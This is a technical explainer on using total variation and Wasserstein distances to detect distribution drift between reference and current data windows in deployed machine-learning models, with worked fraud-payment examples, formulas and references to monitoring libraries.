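# Wasserstein distance and total variation distance as measures of drift between data windows

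## Drift in deployed models and the comparison of two data windows

Total variation distance and Wasserstein distance measure how much two probability distributions differ. Engineers use both to monitor deployed machine-learning models for drift, which is any change over time in the distribution that produces the data. They compute the distance between a window of older data and a window of recent data, and treat a large value as a sign that the model may no longer suit the data it receives.

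Drift matters because most models stay fixed after training. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that a typical system learns from historical data and so reflects the world as it was when the model was created. As the world changes, the model's performance deteriorates.

A company might use a model to label each payment as fraudulent or legitimate. The model has two inputs, the payment type (card, bank transfer or digital wallet), which is a category, and the amount in euros, which is a number. In the training data, most fraud was large bank transfers, so the model gives these a high risk score. When fraudsters find that the company blocks their transfers, they switch to small wallet payments. The model's code and parameters have not changed since release, so it still flags large transfers, most of which are now legitimate, and lets the fraudulent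 wallet payments through.

*Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), a study of Belgian card transactions from March to May 2015, lists customers' changing purchasing habits and new fraud techniques as causes of drift. Because fraudsters change their techniques deliberately, *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes the drift in the fraudulent class as adversarial.

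### The kinds of drift

Write X for the inputs of a payment and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, for example of a €40 wallet payment that is fraudulent. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y given X) = P(Y) · P(X given Y)

Here P(X) is the mix of incoming payments, P(Y given X) is the chance of fraud for a payment with given details, P(Y) is the overall fraud rate, and P(X given Y) describes what fraudulent and legitimate payments each look like. Drift is any change in P(X,Y), and the types of drift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

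Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y given X) stays the same. For example, a large shop adds a wallet button to its checkout and many customers switch to it from cards, but a wallet payment is just as likely to be fraudulent as before. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X given Y) stays the same. This could happen if a criminal group obtains a new batch of stolen accounts and doubles the number of frauds, with the same methods and the same spread of amounts. Concept drift is a change in P(Y given X). For instance, fraudsters might move half of their transfer frauds to wallets while enough honest customers move from wallets to transfers that the totals for each payment type stay the same.

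The table below illustrates the three cases with invented figures. Each cell gives a payment type's share of all payments, followed by the fraud rate within that type.

| | Before | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 70%, 0.2% | 50%, 0.2% | 69.9%, 0.4% | 70%, 0.2% |
| Bank transfer | 20%, 1.0% | 20%, 1.0% | 20.1%, 2.0% | 20%, 0.5% |
| Wallet | 10%, 0.5% | 30%, 0.5% | 10.0%, 1.0% | 10%, 1.5% |
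| Fraud rate overall | 0.39% | 0.45% | 0.78% | 0.39% |

In the covariate-shift column, the mix of payments changes greatly and the overall fraud rate changes only slightly. Under label shift, the fraud rate doubles, but the mix hardly changes because fraud is such a small share of all payments. Under concept drift, the wallet fraud rate triples, but the mix and the overall fraud rate stay the same.

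The kinds of drift can overlap. In the label-shift column, the fraud rate within every payment type has roughly doubled, so P(Y given X) has changed as well. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a monitoring library, gives a medical example. During a pneumonia outbreak, a cough becomes stronger evidence of the disease, although the disease still produces the same symptoms.

Authors also use different terms. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) apply "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, as do Webb and his co-authors. Other writers use "real drift" for a change in P(Y given X) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X), and the survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still uses that pair. Virtual drift can be harmful despite its name. Covariate shift leaves the correct decision for any given payment unchanged, but a model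 that was always poor at judging wallet payments will make about three times as many mistakes on them once their number has tripled.

### Why operators watch the inputs

Comparing a model's predictions with the true labels shows whether it still works, but in payments those labels come late. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long a working fraud system took to block a card after the first fraud on it. It blocked 1% of the compromised cards within an hour and 30% within a day; the large majority took up to a week or ten days. Some frauds were discovered only when cardholders reported them, sometimes weeks later.

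The formal deadlines for disputing a payment are much longer than a month. According to *dispute timeframes*, a guide for merchants from the payment processor Adyen, a cardholder generally has 120 days to dispute a transaction, and in some cases 540. The British regulation on *Notification and rectification of unauthorised or incorrectly executed payment transactions* requires customers to report such payments without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the debit. So a payment with no complaint against it after a month is probably legitimate, but the customer may still dispute it.

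Some labels never arrive. Investigators have time to check only a small part of the alerts, and some customers rarely read their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes. The model's own decisions can also prevent labels from arriving, because a company that rejects a payment may never learn whether it was honest. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an accuracy figure computed from the available labels is biased if the delay or the choice of labelled cases depends on the model or on the label itself. Otherwise, the figure is only out of date.

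The inputs, by contrast, are complete as soon as a payment arrives. Banks have long relied on this in credit scoring. A model predicts whether a borrower will default over the next 12 months, and nobody can check the prediction until those months have passed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how banks meanwhile compare the attributes of current customers with those of customers in the development data.

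This substitute is limited because, without labels, an operator can detect only a change in P(X), a point that *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) takes from earlier work. No distance between inputs could detect the drift in the concept-drift column of the table above if the amounts also kept their old distribution within and across payment types.

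*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a mental-health application in which the label is whether a patient eventually seeks treatment. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. A detector that used labels fired soon after the decline began when labels arrived instantly. It lagged by several steps when labels were delayed by a week, and with realistic delays of months to years it did not fire before the simulation ended. One simulation cannot establish how often input monitoring fails, but this one shows that the absence of an alarm does not prove that a model is still performing well.

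### Windows and empirical distributions

The company cannot observe P(X) directly. It has only a list of payments with time stamps, and a single payment carries almost no information about a distribution. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, therefore estimate distributions over an interval, such as an hour, a day or a week, instead of at an instant. The data from one such interval form a window. The reference window is the standard of comparison, for instance the training data or last week's payments, and the current window is the recent data being examined.

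The empirical distribution of a window of n observations gives each observation the weight 1/n. Suppose a window holds five payments: €10, €12, €12, €30 and €200. Each has weight 1/5, so the value €12 has probability 2/5, and the event "less than €50" has probability 4/5. For numeric data, the empirical cumulative distribution function F(x), the share of observations no greater than x, is often more convenient. In this window, F(12) = 3/5 and F(30) = 4/5. F is a step function that rises from 0 to 1, with a step at each observed amount. Payment types have no natural order, so their empirical distribution is a list of each type's share.

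*One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) defines the distribution of a window as the average of the distributions at each moment, with more weight on moments when more data arrive. If fraudsters change their habits halfway through the current week, that week's window contains a mix of old and new behaviour. The choice of where to place the two windows and how long to make them therefore affects every distance computed from them.

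### From raw data to an alarm

Lu and colleagues divide drift detection into four stages, and most window-based methods fit the scheme.

The first stage is to collect the data. The company might take last week's payments as the reference window and yesterday's as the current one. In the second stage, it summarises each window so that the two can be compared. For payment type, it calculates the share of payments of each type. For the amount, it can either sort the values or count how many fall into each of several bins (under €20, €20 to €50, and so on). Sorting keeps all the information in the sample about the distribution of amounts, and suits the Wasserstein distance. Binning suits total variation, but discards any movement within a bin. In their 2017 study, Webb and colleagues cut each numeric attribute into five bins holding equal numbers of observations.

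In the third stage, the company computes a distance between the two summaries, which gives one number for payment type and another for amount. In the fourth, it decides whether either number is large enough for an alarm. Two samples from the same distribution will almost never be identical, so a distance above zero is not by itself evidence of drift, and the operator needs to estimate how large a distance chance alone would produce. Lu and colleagues call the third stage's result meaningless for drift detection without the fourth.

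The third stage may not deserve most of the attention. In *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022) compared combinations of summary and distance, and concluded that the choice of distance was of minor importance while the choice of summary had a clear effect. For binned data, however, the distances they listed were total variation, Hellinger, Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler, which all use the same bin shares and ignore how far apart the bins are. Agreement among those four is therefore not very surprising. The Wasserstein distance does account for how far apart values are, so the result does not settle whether the choice between it and total variation matters.

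### What makes a distance a metric

In mathematics, a metric is a distance d that is never negative and has three other properties. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is symmetric, meaning d(P,Q) = d(Q,P). It also satisfies the triangle inequality, d(P,R) ≤ d(P,Q) + d(Q,R), so going from P to R through Q is never shorter than going directly. Total variation is a metric, and so is the Wasserstein distance between distributions with a finite mean, which covers every pair of finite windows. When the data are binned, a total variation of zero shows that the two windows have the same share of values in each bin, but the values within the bins may still differ.

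The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not symmetric, so its value can depend on which window comes first. It is the average of log(p/q) under the first distribution, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second distributions give to the same value. In the covariate-shift example, the payment shares were (70%, 20%, 10%) before and (50%, 20%, 30%) after. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.126 from before to after and 0.161 from after to before.

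In 2015, Webb and colleagues thought it credible that the distance from one state of the data to another should equal the distance back, but they admitted that it was not yet clear which properties a drift measure ought to have. By 2017 they held this preference more firmly. They called symmetry between two periods "highly desirable" and favoured the Hellinger and total variation distances because both are metrics. They chose total variation because it is slightly simpler to analyse and faster to compute. The argument for symmetry is strongest when an analyst compares many periods with one another and none of them is the natural starting point. It is weaker for a routine alarm, where the reference window always occupies the same place in the formula, so even an asymmetric measure gives consistent readings.

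The triangle inequality limits how much drift can build up over successive windows. If the Wasserstein distance between the amounts in weeks one and two is €3, and the distance between weeks two and three is €4, then the distance between weeks one and three is at most €7. It may be much less if the change in week three partly reversed the change in week two.

### The two distances and their common alternatives

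Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is measured in the units of the data, such as euros for payment amounts. For a single numeric feature, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives this and other equivalent forms.

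Four other measures are common in drift monitoring. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the same two cumulative functions, so it needs ordered values and does not suit payment types. The Hellinger distance takes the square root of every probability, then computes the straight-line distance between the two resulting lists. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint, which makes it symmetric and keeps it finite. The population stability index, the usual choice in credit scoring, adds up (p − q) · log(p/q) over all categories. It equals the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions and becomes infinite if a category occurs in only one window.

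## Total variation distance: how it is computed and what its value means

Written as a formula, the total variation distance (TV) between two distributions P and Q is:

TV(P,Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

Suppose that cards made up 60% of payments last week, bank transfers 30% and wallets 10%, and that this week the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. An event is any set of payment types, such as "card or wallet". Leaving out the empty set and the set of all three types, whose probabilities cannot change, there are six:

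| Event | Last week | This week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Transfer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wallet | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Card or transfer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Card or wallet | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Transfer or wallet | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The largest difference is 0.10, so TV is 0.10. The combined share of any set of payment types has therefore changed by at most ten percentage points.

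### Equivalent forms

Checking every event soon becomes impractical, because k payment types give 2^k events, which is more than a million for 20 types. Fortunately there is a short cut. The event with the largest difference contains every type whose share rose and no type whose share fell, since including a falling type would only reduce the difference. TV is therefore the sum of all the rises. It is also the sum of all the falls, because the shares add up to 100% in both weeks. Adding up the absolute differences counts rises and falls together, so TV is half the total:

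TV = ½ Σ |p − q| = ½ (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10

TV can exceed the change in any single category. Suppose the company splits cards into debit and credit, each of which fell from 30% to 25%, and wallets into two brands, each of which rose from 5% to 10%. No category changed by more than 0.05, but TV is still 0.10.

TV can also be calculated from the overlap between the two windows. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share for each type, which is 0.50 for cards, 0.30 for transfers and 0.10 for wallets. These add up to 0.90, so TV is again 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.

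TV is also the smallest probability that a payment drawn from last week's distribution and one drawn from this week's differ in type, over all couplings of the two draws. A coupling is a way of drawing the two payments together, possibly with one depending on the other, so that each taken alone has the right distribution. If the draws are independent, their types match with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.41 and differ with probability 0.59. The best coupling makes both payments cards with probability 0.50, both transfers with probability 0.30 and both wallets with probability 0.10. With the remaining probability of 0.10, it pairs a card from last week with a wallet from this week, so TV is 0.10. No coupling can produce more matches, because the probability that both payments are of a given type can't exceed that type's share in either week.

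A TV of 0.10 means that a net 10% of the probability mass has changed category. The final shares and the TV are the same whether 10% of payments moved from cards to wallets, or 15% moved from cards to wallets and 5% from wallets to cards.

### Guessing which window a payment came from

If a fair coin toss picks one of the two weeks and a payment is drawn at random from it, someone who sees only the payment type does best to guess last week for a card and this week for a wallet. A transfer is equally likely in both weeks, so either guess is as good. This strategy is right with probability ½ (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.20) = 0.55. In general, the best strategy is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 50% when the distributions are equal and 100% when they share no outcomes. By this measure a TV of 0.10 is a modest shift, since seeing the payment type raises the chance of a correct guess only from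 50% to 55%.

Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use this relation in reverse to measure how closely synthetic data resemble real data. They train a classifier to tell the two apart and compute 1 minus twice its error rate. The result is a lower bound on TV, because the best possible classifier might make fewer errors. For example, a classifier that is right 60% of the time implies a TV of at least 0.20.

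The error rate has to be measured on records outside the training set, because a classifier that had memorised its training records would make no errors on them, which would imply a TV of 1 even between identical distributions. A low bound is weak evidence that two windows are alike, since the classifier may be poor. Tao and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions and a suitable type of classifier, the estimate converges to the true TV, and converges faster when the distributions are farther apart. This faster convergence is less useful in drift monitoring, where the operator wants to catch a shift while it is still small.

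### Binning and smoothing continuous data

TV is harder to use with payment amounts than with payment types because it treats amounts one cent apart as entirely different values. Suppose the reference window holds payments of €10.20, €31.75 and €84.10, and the current window holds payments of €10.21, €31.76 and €84.11. The event "the amount is €10.20, €31.75 or €84.10" has probability 1 in the reference window's empirical distribution and 0 in the current window's, so TV is 1, its maximum.

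The same happens with two samples of any size from a single continuous distribution, because they practically never share a value. *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (2020) concludes that this way of estimating TV is "bound to fail". The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that the estimator is not consistent, which means that it need not approach the true value as the sample grows. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) proves that the corresponding estimate of the Wasserstein distance does converge if the data lie within a bounded range. Real amounts do sometimes repeat, since many goods cost €9.99, but this only brings the TV between raw samples somewhat below 1.

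The operator therefore has to group or smooth the amounts before computing TV. The simplest method is binning, which hides any movement inside a bin. Suppose payments between €20 and €35 fall from 20% to 10% of the total, payments between €35 and €50 rise from 10% to 20%, and nothing else changes. TV is 0.10, but a single bin from €20 to €50 holds 30% of payments in both windows, so the binned TV is 0.

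Binning can reduce the TV between two distributions but never increase it, because every combination of bins is an event and the binned TV is the largest difference in probability over only those events. A binned TV computed from samples, however, can exceed the true TV because it includes chance differences between the windows. These differences add up as the bins become finer, and the TV reaches 1 once every observation has its own bin.

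In *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, Webb, Lee and colleagues divided numeric data into five equal-frequency bins because they knew of no way to compute TV for such data without strong assumptions about the shape of the distribution. They set the bin edges once, using the data from all periods together, so any two periods can be compared.

A live monitor cannot use future data to set the bin edges, so it would normally take them from the reference window. Each bin then holds 20% of the reference data, and TV cannot exceed 0.80. Even if every current payment were larger than any in the reference window, all of them would fall into the top bin, which already held 20% of the reference data. This maximum matters when choosing an alarm threshold.

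IBM's monitoring software instead estimates a smooth density curve for the training data and another for the production data, according to IBM's *Feature drift evaluation metric*. It evaluates both curves at equally spaced points between the smallest and largest values in either set, adds up the absolute differences between the curves, and divides by the total area under them. That area should be 2, as IBM's *Drift v2 evaluations* explains, so dividing by it has the same effect as multiplying by ½ in the formula for categories.

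A common way to estimate a density is to replace each observation with a small bump and add up the bumps. The width of the bumps matters in the same way as bin width, because wide bumps blur real shifts and very narrow ones push TV towards 1.

Each method has a weakness with payment amounts. Five equal-frequency bins are coarse, although one payment of €50,000 barely affects them because they depend only on the order of the amounts. In IBM's method, the same payment stretches the grid. If the grid had 1,000 points, they would lie about €50 apart, and most everyday purchases would fall between the first two. Taking logarithms of the amounts first would reduce this problem without changing the true TV, which depends only on the probability of each value, not on how far apart the values are.

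IBM treats a numeric feature as discrete if it has fewer distinct values than the binary logarithm of the number of records, which means at most 19 values for a million payments. For a model's output metadata, IBM's *wxgov output metadata drift metric* prescribes TV and the overlap for continuous columns and the Jensen-Shannon distance for discrete ones. TV is therefore not used for categories, even though it needs no smoothing there. IBM also lists TV and one minus the overlap as separate measures, but they are the same quantity for two densities, so an alarm from both is no stronger evidence of drift than an alarm from one.

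### Separate measures for inputs and classes

Webb and colleagues apply TV to several distributions, to show which part of the data has drifted. For the inputs P(X) and the classes P(Y), they use the half-sum formula directly. The conditional distributions need an average, because there is one distribution of inputs for each class and one distribution of classes for each combination of inputs:

Drift of inputs given class = Σ w(y) · TV between the two windows' P(X given Y = y), over all classes y

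Drift of class given inputs = Σ w(x) · TV between the two windows' P(Y given X = x), over all input combinations x

The weight w is the average of the probabilities that y, or x, has in the two windows.

These weights make the measures hard to interpret when one class is rare. In the earlier concept-drift example, the fraud rate fell from 1.0% to 0.5% for transfers (20% of payments) and rose from 0.5% to 1.5% for wallets (10%). With only two classes, the TV for one payment type is the change in its fraud rate. The drift of class given inputs is therefore 0.20 × 0.005 + 0.10 × 0.010 = 0.002, which looks negligible although the wallet fraud rate has tripled. The drift of inputs given class is also 0.002. But among the frauds alone, TV is 0.26, because the wallets' share of them rises from 13% to 38%. A company that looks for fraud should compute the figure for each class separately. Webb and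 colleagues also plot their results by class.

One example uses satellite data on land use in France. The inputs for each point are seven spectral bands and three indices, for vegetation, water and brightness, taken from images of 5 May and 29 November 2013. The class is the land use, such as wheat or maize. It comes from a map for the whole year, so every point has the same class on both dates.

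| Distribution | TV between May and November |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.68 |
| Classes | 0.00 |
| Inputs given class | 0.76 |
| Class given inputs | 0.48 |

Class given inputs can drift by 0.48 even when the classes do not drift at all, as a simplified case shows. Suppose there are 50 wheat fields and 50 maize fields. In May, all the wheat fields are green and all the maize fields are bare. In November, after the harvest, five wheat fields are green and the other 95 fields are bare. Half of the fields are wheat on both dates, so the class drift is zero. But a bare field was always maize in May, and in November it has a 47% chance of being wheat. Green fields are wheat on both dates, so they add no drift, and averaging over the fields from both dates gives a drift of class given inputs of 0.34. A model that had learned in May to label bare soil as maize would be wrong about nearly half of the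 bare fields in November.

P(X) can change while P(Y) and P(Y given X) both stay the same. For example, if cards and wallets had the same fraud rate, customers could switch from one to the other without changing the overall fraud rate or the rate within each type. Webb and colleagues' claim that P(Y given X) must change if P(X) changes and P(Y) doesn't is therefore too strong. In the satellite data, the distribution of class given inputs drifted because crops look different in different seasons.

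The drift of inputs given class is higher than the drift of inputs alone because changes in different classes can cancel out when the classes are combined. If one crop turns from green to bare while another turns from bare to green, the mix of green and bare land may stay the same. Because the class shares are constant here, the drift of inputs given class, 0.76, equals the TV between the joint distributions P(X,Y), which is the total drift.

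All these figures depend on how many inputs the analyst combines, since TV cannot fall as features are added. The single input that drifted most was the near-infrared band, which chlorophyll reflects strongly. The drift of class given inputs was low for each input alone but reached 0.34 for some pairs. Ten inputs with five bins each allow almost ten million combinations. If a combination occurs in only one window, the other window has no class distribution to compare, so the analyst has to adopt some convention.

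### The objection that total variation is too sensitive

*Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) argues that total variation distance is "overly sensitive" for practical purposes. The paper defines it as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. Its values therefore run from 0 to 2, although the paper gives the range as 0 to 1. Halving values computed this way gives the 0 to 1 scale used here.

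The paper's example uses two distributions that differ only in whether they include numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. One such pair could be a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the same distribution with those numbers removed and their probability shared out evenly among the rest. Numbers with that digit have probability 0.10 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, so TV is 0.10 (0.2 in the paper). This is as large as when a tenth of all payments moved from cards to wallets, but hardly any user would care about a difference in the ninth decimal digit.

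Their second argument is that a large TV may be impossible to detect from a reasonable amount of data. They cite a result by Batu and others for data with n possible values. Any detection method will probably fail to tell apart some pairs of distributions with a TV of at least 1/6 (1/3 in the paper), unless it has on the order of n^(2/3) observations or more. On the real line n is infinite, so no fixed sample size is enough.

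In *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010) acknowledge that the proof of this result in their original conference paper was incomplete, and use later methods by Valiant to establish the bound. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, then showed that the necessary number of observations is, up to a constant factor, the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2)/ε², where ε is twice the TV.

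Amounts of up to €10,000, counted in cents, have a million possible values. To detect every shift with a TV of 0.10, the formula gives about 85,000 payments per window, multiplied by an unknown constant. With five bins instead of a million values, it gives 56, again multiplied by a constant. These figures are for the worst case, and many shifts are much easier to detect. However, the formula assumes that there is either a large shift or none at all. If the operator wants to detect large shifts but ignore small ones, the number of payments needed grows almost in proportion to n, the number of possible values, as Chan and colleagues point out.

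To remedy this, Kifer and colleagues propose considering fewer events. The user chooses a family of events that matter, and the A-distance is the largest difference in probability over that family, so it can never exceed TV. The paper also multiplies this distance by 2. If the family consists of all events of the form "the amount is at most x", the A-distance is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, or twice that statistic with the paper's factor.

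The choice of family affects which changes the distance can detect. Suppose that payments under €20 rise from 20% to 30% of all payments, those between €20 and €50 fall from 60% to 40%, and those above €50 rise from 20% to 30%, with no change in the pattern inside each range. TV is 0.20, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is only 0.10 because the cumulative shares differ by at most that much. If the family consists of all intervals, it includes "between €20 and €50", and the distance is again 0.20. The interval whose share changed most also gives the operator an understandable explanation of the result.

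With a suitable family of events, the necessary sample size depends on how flexible the family is rather than on the number of possible values. Kifer and colleagues measure this flexibility by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. Intervals have dimension 2, because an interval can contain both, either or neither of two points, but it cannot contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. The family of all events has no such limit. It can always pick out exactly the values that occur in one window, which is why the TV between raw samples of continuous data is 1.

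Binned TV is an A-distance whose family of sets consists of all unions of bins. The objection therefore applies mainly to TV without bins. With five bins, a change in the ninth decimal digit would have almost no effect on the distance.

Kifer and colleagues also question whether equal differences in probability should carry equal weight. A fall from 50% to 40% and a fall from 10% to 0% both contribute 0.10, although the second may be more significant. They propose a variant that divides each difference by the square root of the event's average probability, or of one minus that average, if that is smaller. The first fall then scores 0.15 and the second 0.45. The variant also detects a new kind of payment with less data. If the payment's share rises from zero to η, the sample size that guarantees detection is roughly proportional to 1/η, compared with 1/η² for the ordinary A-distance.

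## Wasserstein distance: how it is computed and what its value means

Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance (W1) depends on how far apart the values are. In the earlier example, three payments each rose by one cent, and the total variation between the raw samples was 1, its maximum. W1 between the same two windows is €0.01, because each payment has to move by one cent to turn the first window into the second.

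### Transport plans

A transport plan is a set of instructions for turning one distribution into another. Each instruction gives an amount of probability mass, the value it leaves and the value it goes to. Together, the instructions must remove exactly the mass that the first distribution has at each value, and deliver exactly the mass that the second has. An instruction costs the mass multiplied by the distance it travels, and W1 is the lowest total cost of any plan:

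W1(P,Q) = min Σ (mass moved from x to y) · |x − y|, over all plans from P to Q

The masses add up to 1, so this total is also the average distance that the mass travels.

Suppose the reference window holds payments of €20, €30, €40 and €50, and the current window holds €25, €30, €45 and €70. Each payment has mass 1/4. One plan moves €20 to €70, leaves €30 where it is, and moves €40 to €45 and €50 to €25. The average distance moved is (50 + 0 + 5 + 25)/4 = €20. Another plan moves €20 to €25, leaves €30 where it is, and moves €40 to €45 and €50 to €70. Its average distance is (5 + 0 + 5 + 20)/4 = €7.50. No plan has a smaller average, so W1 is €7.50.

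A transport plan is a coupling, which also appeared in one of the forms of total variation. Across all couplings, total variation is the smallest probability that the two payments differ, and W1 is the smallest average difference between them. The two measures would be equal if any two different values were exactly one unit apart. W1 depends on the distances between values, and payment types have no natural distances between them. *Which test is the best?* (2022), a comparison of drift measures by the monitoring software maker Evidently AI, applies W1 only to numeric features.

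Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781, after studying how builders of fortifications moved earth from ditches to ramparts. His version sends all the mass at one point to a single destination. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) explains that Leonid Kantorovich later allowed the mass at one point to split between several destinations. Splitting is usually necessary when two windows hold different numbers of payments.

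The distance is named after Leonid Vaserstein, who used it in 1969. The mathematician Cédric Villani calls this name "very questionable" because several people had discovered the distance independently. De Angelis and Gray (2021) reproduce his note in *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs*. The other common name, earth mover's distance, became established through work on image processing by Rubner and others, according to *Surrogate-Assisted Framework for SI-Compliant Interconnect Design Optimization Using the Earth Mover's Distance* (2026).

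### Matching sorted values

Four payments can be paired with four others in 24 ways, and ten with ten in more than three million. For a single numeric feature, there is no need to search through these pairings, because the total distance is lowest when the smallest reference value is paired with the smallest current value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.

Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves this by swapping destinations. Suppose a plan moves €40 to €70 and €50 to €45, so that the larger reference payment gets the smaller current one. The distances add up to 30 + 5 = €35. If the two payments swap destinations, €40 goes to €45 and €50 goes to €70, and the total falls to 5 + 20 = €25. The first plan carried mass up from €45 to €50 and other mass down over the same stretch, and the swap removes both journeys. Such a swap never raises the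 cost, and after enough swaps the whole plan is in sorted order. For two windows of n payments each, therefore:

W1 = (1/n) Σ |x(i) − y(i)|

Here x(i) and y(i) are the i-th smallest values in the two windows.

Swapping the destinations of two payments sometimes leaves the average distance moved unchanged, so several plans can achieve the minimum. If payments of €10 and €20 become €20 and €30, the sorted plan moves each payment by €10. Leaving the €20 payment in place and moving the other from €10 to €30 also gives an average of €10. These plans show only the least movement that would account for the change, not what customers did. The windows contain different payments, perhaps from different people.

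W1 belongs to a family of distances. The distance of order p averages the p-th powers of the distances moved and then takes the p-th root. For windows of equal size, *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) gives the formula:

Wp = ((1/n) Σ |x(i) − y(i)|^p)^(1/p)

In the four-payment example, W2 is the square root of (25 + 0 + 25 + 400)/4, or €10.61. The move from €50 to €70 contributes 400 of the 450 in that sum, but only 20 of the 30 in the sum for W1. Higher orders give more weight to long movements, and Wp is never smaller than W1.

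### The area between the cumulative functions

W1 is also the area between the two windows' cumulative distribution functions, which give the share of payments up to each amount:

W1 = ∫ |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)| dx

Both functions are flat between one observed amount and the next, so in the example the area consists of rectangles:

| Range | F_ref | F_cur | Difference | Width (€) | Area (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
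| €20 to €25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| €25 to €30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| €30 to €40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| €40 to €45 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| €45 to €50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| €50 to €70 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 20 | 5.00 |
| Total | | | | | 7.50 |

The lowest cost equals the area because of how much mass every plan must carry past each amount. For example, all four reference payments are below €60, but only three of the current ones are, so every plan must carry at least a quarter of the mass past €60. In general, every plan must carry at least |F_ref(t) − F_cur(t)| past the amount t. Mass that travels from €50 to €70 passes every amount in between, so a plan's cost is the mass that passes t, added up over all t, and it cannot be less than the area. The sorted plan's cost equals the area because the plan never carries mass past the same amount in both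 directions. De Angelis and Gray give a full proof along similar lines, starting from a formula that Vallender published in 1974.

The two formulas for W1 measure the same area. The table divides it into vertical strips, one for each range of amounts, while the sorted formula divides it into horizontal strips of height 1/n, each as long as the gap between two matched payments. Horizontal strips also work for windows of different sizes, where W1 is the average gap between the two windows' quantiles. An operator can estimate it by hand by averaging the gaps at the 5th, 15th, 25th and so on up to the 95th percentile, although this may miss movement among the very largest payments.

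### Computing W1 for real windows

When the windows differ in size, the procedure in Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, goes through both sorted lists and moves as much mass as it can at each step. Suppose the reference window holds €20 and €40, with mass 1/2 each, and the current window holds €20, €30 and €50, with mass 1/3 each. The steps are:

| From | To | Mass | Cost (€) |
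|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €20 | 1/3 | 0 |
| €20 | €30 | 1/6 | 1.67 |
| €40 | €30 | 1/6 | 1.67 |
| €40 | €50 | 1/3 | 3.33 |

W1 is €6.67. For windows of n and m payments, the plan never needs more than n + m − 1 movements.

Software can use the area formula instead, and then does not need the plan. SciPy's *wasserstein_distance*, a function in a widely used Python library, documents both definitions. Its code, which a programmer quotes in *scipy stats wasserstein distance implementation*, takes these steps:

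1. Sort each window, and merge all the values into one sorted list.
2. Calculate the gap between each value in the merged list and the next.
3. For each gap, find the share of each window at or below the gap's lower end.
4. Multiply the absolute difference between the two shares by the gap, and add up the results.

The function also accepts weights, so it can work from counts. In one of SciPy's examples, the values 0 and 1 have weights 3 and 1 in the first distribution and 2 and 2 in the second. A quarter of the mass has to move one unit, so the distance is 0.25.

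Sorting takes most of the computing time in the one-dimensional method, on the order of n log n steps for n payments per window. General transport problems, including those with many dimensions, take on the order of n³ log n steps, according to *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019). For 10,000 payments per window, sorting therefore takes about 100 million times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. The one-dimensional method also needs less memory because it stores only the payments themselves. A general method stores the distance between every pair of payments, which would be a trillion numbers for windows of a million payments each.

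A monitor still has to keep the reference data, in full or in summary, to compare each new window with it. According to *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, part of the documentation for the NannyML monitoring library, the library by default keeps the exact values if the reference data have fewer than 10,000 rows. Otherwise, it divides the range into bins of equal width and keeps only the bin edges and frequencies.

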